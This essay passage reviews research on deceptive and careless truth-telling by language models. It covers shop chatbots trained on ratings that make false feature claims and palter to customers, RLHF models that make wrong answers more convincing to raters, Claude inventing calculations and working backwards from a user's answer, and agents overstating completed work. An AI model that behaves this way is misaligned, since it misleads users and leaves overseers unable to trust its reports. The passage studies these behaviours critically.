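*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It studied chatbots that most of the same researchers had trained for *RLHS*. The chatbots worked in an imaginary shop, where a customer wanted one feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave, but could see only the prices of three products. The chatbot also had a list of the products' features, which was sometimes incomplete. In training, a rater read conversations from two shops and chose the more satisfying service, without finding out whether the product met the customer's needs.

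In training, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings instead of people. In all ten scenarios used to compare it with people, it preferred the same shop as the human majority.

The table shows how often the chatbots claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's list said | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
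|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In the microwave example, the list didn't specify whether the cheapest model had a quick-start button. Before the training, the chatbot told the customer so. Afterwards, it claimed that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

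These false claims meet the definition of deception that Kenton and colleagues borrowed from biology, which "Sydney" did not meet. Under that definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's mistaken response benefits the signaller. A customer who wrongly believes that the microwave has the button is more satisfied, and the training rewarded satisfaction. Larry Wright's test of function gives much the same result, since the model makes the claims largely because customers believe them. The reward also serves as the ulterior motive that Tigard couldn't find in language models.

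The chatbots also misled customers without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. It rose by 57.8%, more than any other kind of bullshit they measured. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%.

One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The product list showed that a $302 model had one but didn't specify whether a $268 model did. Before the training, the chatbot recommended the $302 model. Afterwards it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its price and called the other "a bit more expensive". It didn't mention that only the $302 model was known to have the filter.

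Paltering also became more harmful to customers. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase at −1 if the product lacked the feature, zero if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before the training and 0.89 lower after it. The difference associated with unverified claims hardly changed.

The counts of paltering are less reliable than the counts of false claims. Another language model did the labelling, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 70% of a sample of cases. The annotators barely agreed with one another. Paltering also depends on an intention to mislead, which nobody can observe in the text, whereas anyone can check a claim that a product has a feature against the list of features.

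The same training raised the four kinds of bullshit less on other tests, by 8% to 10% on a wider set of 2,400 scenarios and by 4% to 10% on political questions.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues wanted to measure indifference to truth directly, so they proposed a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ] × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the spread of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is a correlation, from −1 to 1, between what the model believes and what it claims.

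The researchers measured belief by asking the model whether the product had the feature, offering "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and taking the probability it assigned to "yes". They used a language model to classify what the chatbot had claimed in its reply.

Suppose a model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it claims the feature for the first two and denies it for the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims the feature for the first and last and denies it for the middle two, the average probability is 0.5 in both groups, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

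Rating-based training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. A simpler comparison, which needs no measure of belief, is consistent with this. The association between the chatbot's list and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

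A dishonest model can also have a low index. A liar who reversed every answer in the example would still score 0.01, because lies depend on beliefs as closely as honest claims do. Liang and colleagues point this out and use the sign of *r* to distinguish lying from honesty. The liar's low score fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, pay attention to the truth.

A high index is harder to interpret than they allow. Suppose an honest seller and a dishonest one each describe the four products. A model that imitates both perfectly makes eight statements, each determined entirely by what the model believes and whom it is imitating. Its average belief is 0.5 for both the claims and the denials, so the index is 1. A model that ignores its beliefs gets the same score as one that uses them to imitate two different speakers accurately, and for a pure imitator that distinction matters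 most.

Another problem is that the belief question has no "don't know" option, so when the list leaves a feature unspecified, the model has to guess, and the guess is counted as its belief. The same network also produces the belief and the claim, so training could change both.

Liang and colleagues also report high indices for GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987), but these are a poor guide to how far the models fell short of disclosing every weakness. Liang and colleagues computed them only on scenarios with a weakness that the assistant ought to disclose. An assistant that disclosed every weakness would make the same claim every time, so the correlation would be undefined and the assistant would get no score.

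### Whether the starting model was an imitator

*Machine Bullshit* calls the models "base" models before the training on ratings, but its experiment probably doesn't compare a pure imitator with an assistant. In the sample replies from before that training, the chatbot already writes "I'd be happy to help you with that" and finishes by asking whether the customer would like to know more. A base model can write this way when the prompt sets up a conversation with a shop, but such consistent politeness suggests that Meta had already trained the model as an assistant. Meta published both models in base and chat versions, and neither paper specifies that it started from the base version.

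The experiment is therefore good evidence about what one kind of reward adds, but it can't show how much of an assistant's bullshit comes from imitation and how much from post-training.

Some of this behavior needs no further training. In the wider set of scenarios, one prompt casts the model as a car salesperson trying to sell a red car with engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini calls the car "definitely eye-catching" and suggests that the misfires may be an easy fix for someone handy. A good imitator of car salespeople would write something similar. Prompting models to serve both a company and its customer raised unverified claims by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without changing either model's parameters.

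### Raters who can't check

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied RLHF on two tasks where answers are hard for people to check: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge each result. The training made the models no better at either task, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

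Imitation could have caused the original mistakes, since the models made plenty before the training, but the training made them more convincing.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human ratings builds in this fault, because raters prefer complete, polished and confident answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. On this account, training rewards a model for seeming sincere and well informed, whether or not it has evidence for what it states. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" to truth rather than deception, because the model has no intentions.

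This is a better argument than the one Hicks and colleagues made from next-token prediction, because ratings, unlike the log loss, reward a model for being convincing. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that the preferences encode no truth. A rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can reward a model for getting it right.

DeVilling's examples are also weaker than the argument. In one, a user asks an assistant with no clock for the time in Tokyo, and it answers 3:47 PM. When the user objects, the assistant apologises and admits that it can't know. A base model would very likely have given a time as well, because people who answer that question in writing have usually looked at a clock. The ratings didn't remove this fault, but the example doesn't show that they caused it.

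Imitation also produces a gap between a model's probabilities and its wording, and the essay is more persuasive about this gap. A model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", readers have no warning about the 15 that are wrong. DeVilling wants training to reward wording that matches the evidence.

### Showing the rater what happened next

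The imaginary shop also provides evidence for the other side. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained the same kinds of models by the same methods, but let the rater see the result of the purchase, simulated by a language model, before choosing between the two shops. They then tested both versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people.

| Result with human customers | Trained on ratings given at once | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
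|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers were almost equally pleased at first, so nobody who looked only at immediate satisfaction would have noticed the difference.

The effect went beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented statements, the starting model scored an average of 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. So reinforcement learning can make a model more truthful, even on subjects outside the training.

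The delayed ratings could still miss a false claim. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two products on the chatbot's list had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot called the $950 one the only suitable option. The simulated outcome showed the customer that this dishwasher had the racks but gave no information about the products the customer didn't buy, so the customer had no reason to complain.

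OpenAI found that training on more ordinary ratings also made models more truthful. InstructGPT made up information missing from its source text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In the GPT-4 report, the base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but post-training greatly improved its score. The same post-training made its calibration worse, so a model can become more truthful and less well calibrated at the same time.

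Post-training can also use a signal that imitation training leaves almost unused. In the chat version of Gemma 2, the name-familiarity components that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base model strongly affected whether the model refused to answer. The researchers concluded that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism.

### An invented calculation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant. They also found the model making up arithmetic. Their method traces which parts of the network contribute to each word, so they could compare Claude's written reasoning with its internal calculation.

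When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched its internal computation. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote down a value as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. They called this bullshitting, citing Frankfurt's sense of the word. In a third case, the user suggested an answer, and Claude worked backwards from it to choose an intermediate value that would lead to the user's number.

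This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer, because it shows that the written explanation didn't describe what the network did. It doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. People who write down a cosine have nearly always used a calculator, so a model can learn to state a value there from imitation alone. Working backwards from the user's answer looks more like something ratings would encourage, since people like to hear that they are right. But people also rationalise in writing, so a model could learn this from imitation too, and the researchers did not run the same comparison on the base model.

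### Assistants that overstate their work

By 2026 the complaint had shifted from single answers to long tasks. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI agents regularly make their work look better than it is. He drew mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When given a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts, usually the harder ones, without saying so. Its reports tended to contain long lists of what it had done, sometimes with check marks.

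Greenblatt had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. He attributes the overselling mostly to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where work that looks finished can get as much reward as work that is finished. The shop experiment worked the same way, with a customer instead of a grader. On conceptual writing, which is even harder to check, the models often seemed to be "just bullshitting", and Greenblatt suspects this has partly separate causes.

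The essay reports one expert's experience on tasks chosen from near the limit of what the models could do, and it gives no counts. Opus 4.6 was noticeably better than Opus 4.5, and Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, though not on those that are hardest to check.

A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge its work accurately. Greenblatt had already granted that many of the examples could reflect either. The essay's best evidence against incapacity is that the model typically answers "no" at once when a user asks whether it completed all the instructions. Chen and colleagues treated Codex as capable of something if a better prompt could bring it out. By that standard, the model Greenblatt describes seems capable of judging its work.

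But the question invites a "no", since people seldom ask it when they are satisfied. A fair test would also ask the model the same question after jobs it had finished. If it said it hadn't finished those either, its confessions would carry no information. If it answered correctly in both cases, an inability to report accurately would no longer explain the misleading report.

That would still leave two possibilities. The model may have registered that the job was unfinished and left this out of the report, which would be close to deception. Or it may have written the report without checking, and checked only when the user asked, which is what Fisher means by mindless bullshitting. Because the two reports could be identical word for word, researchers would have to look at what happens inside the model while it writes, as Anthropic's researchers did with the cosine.
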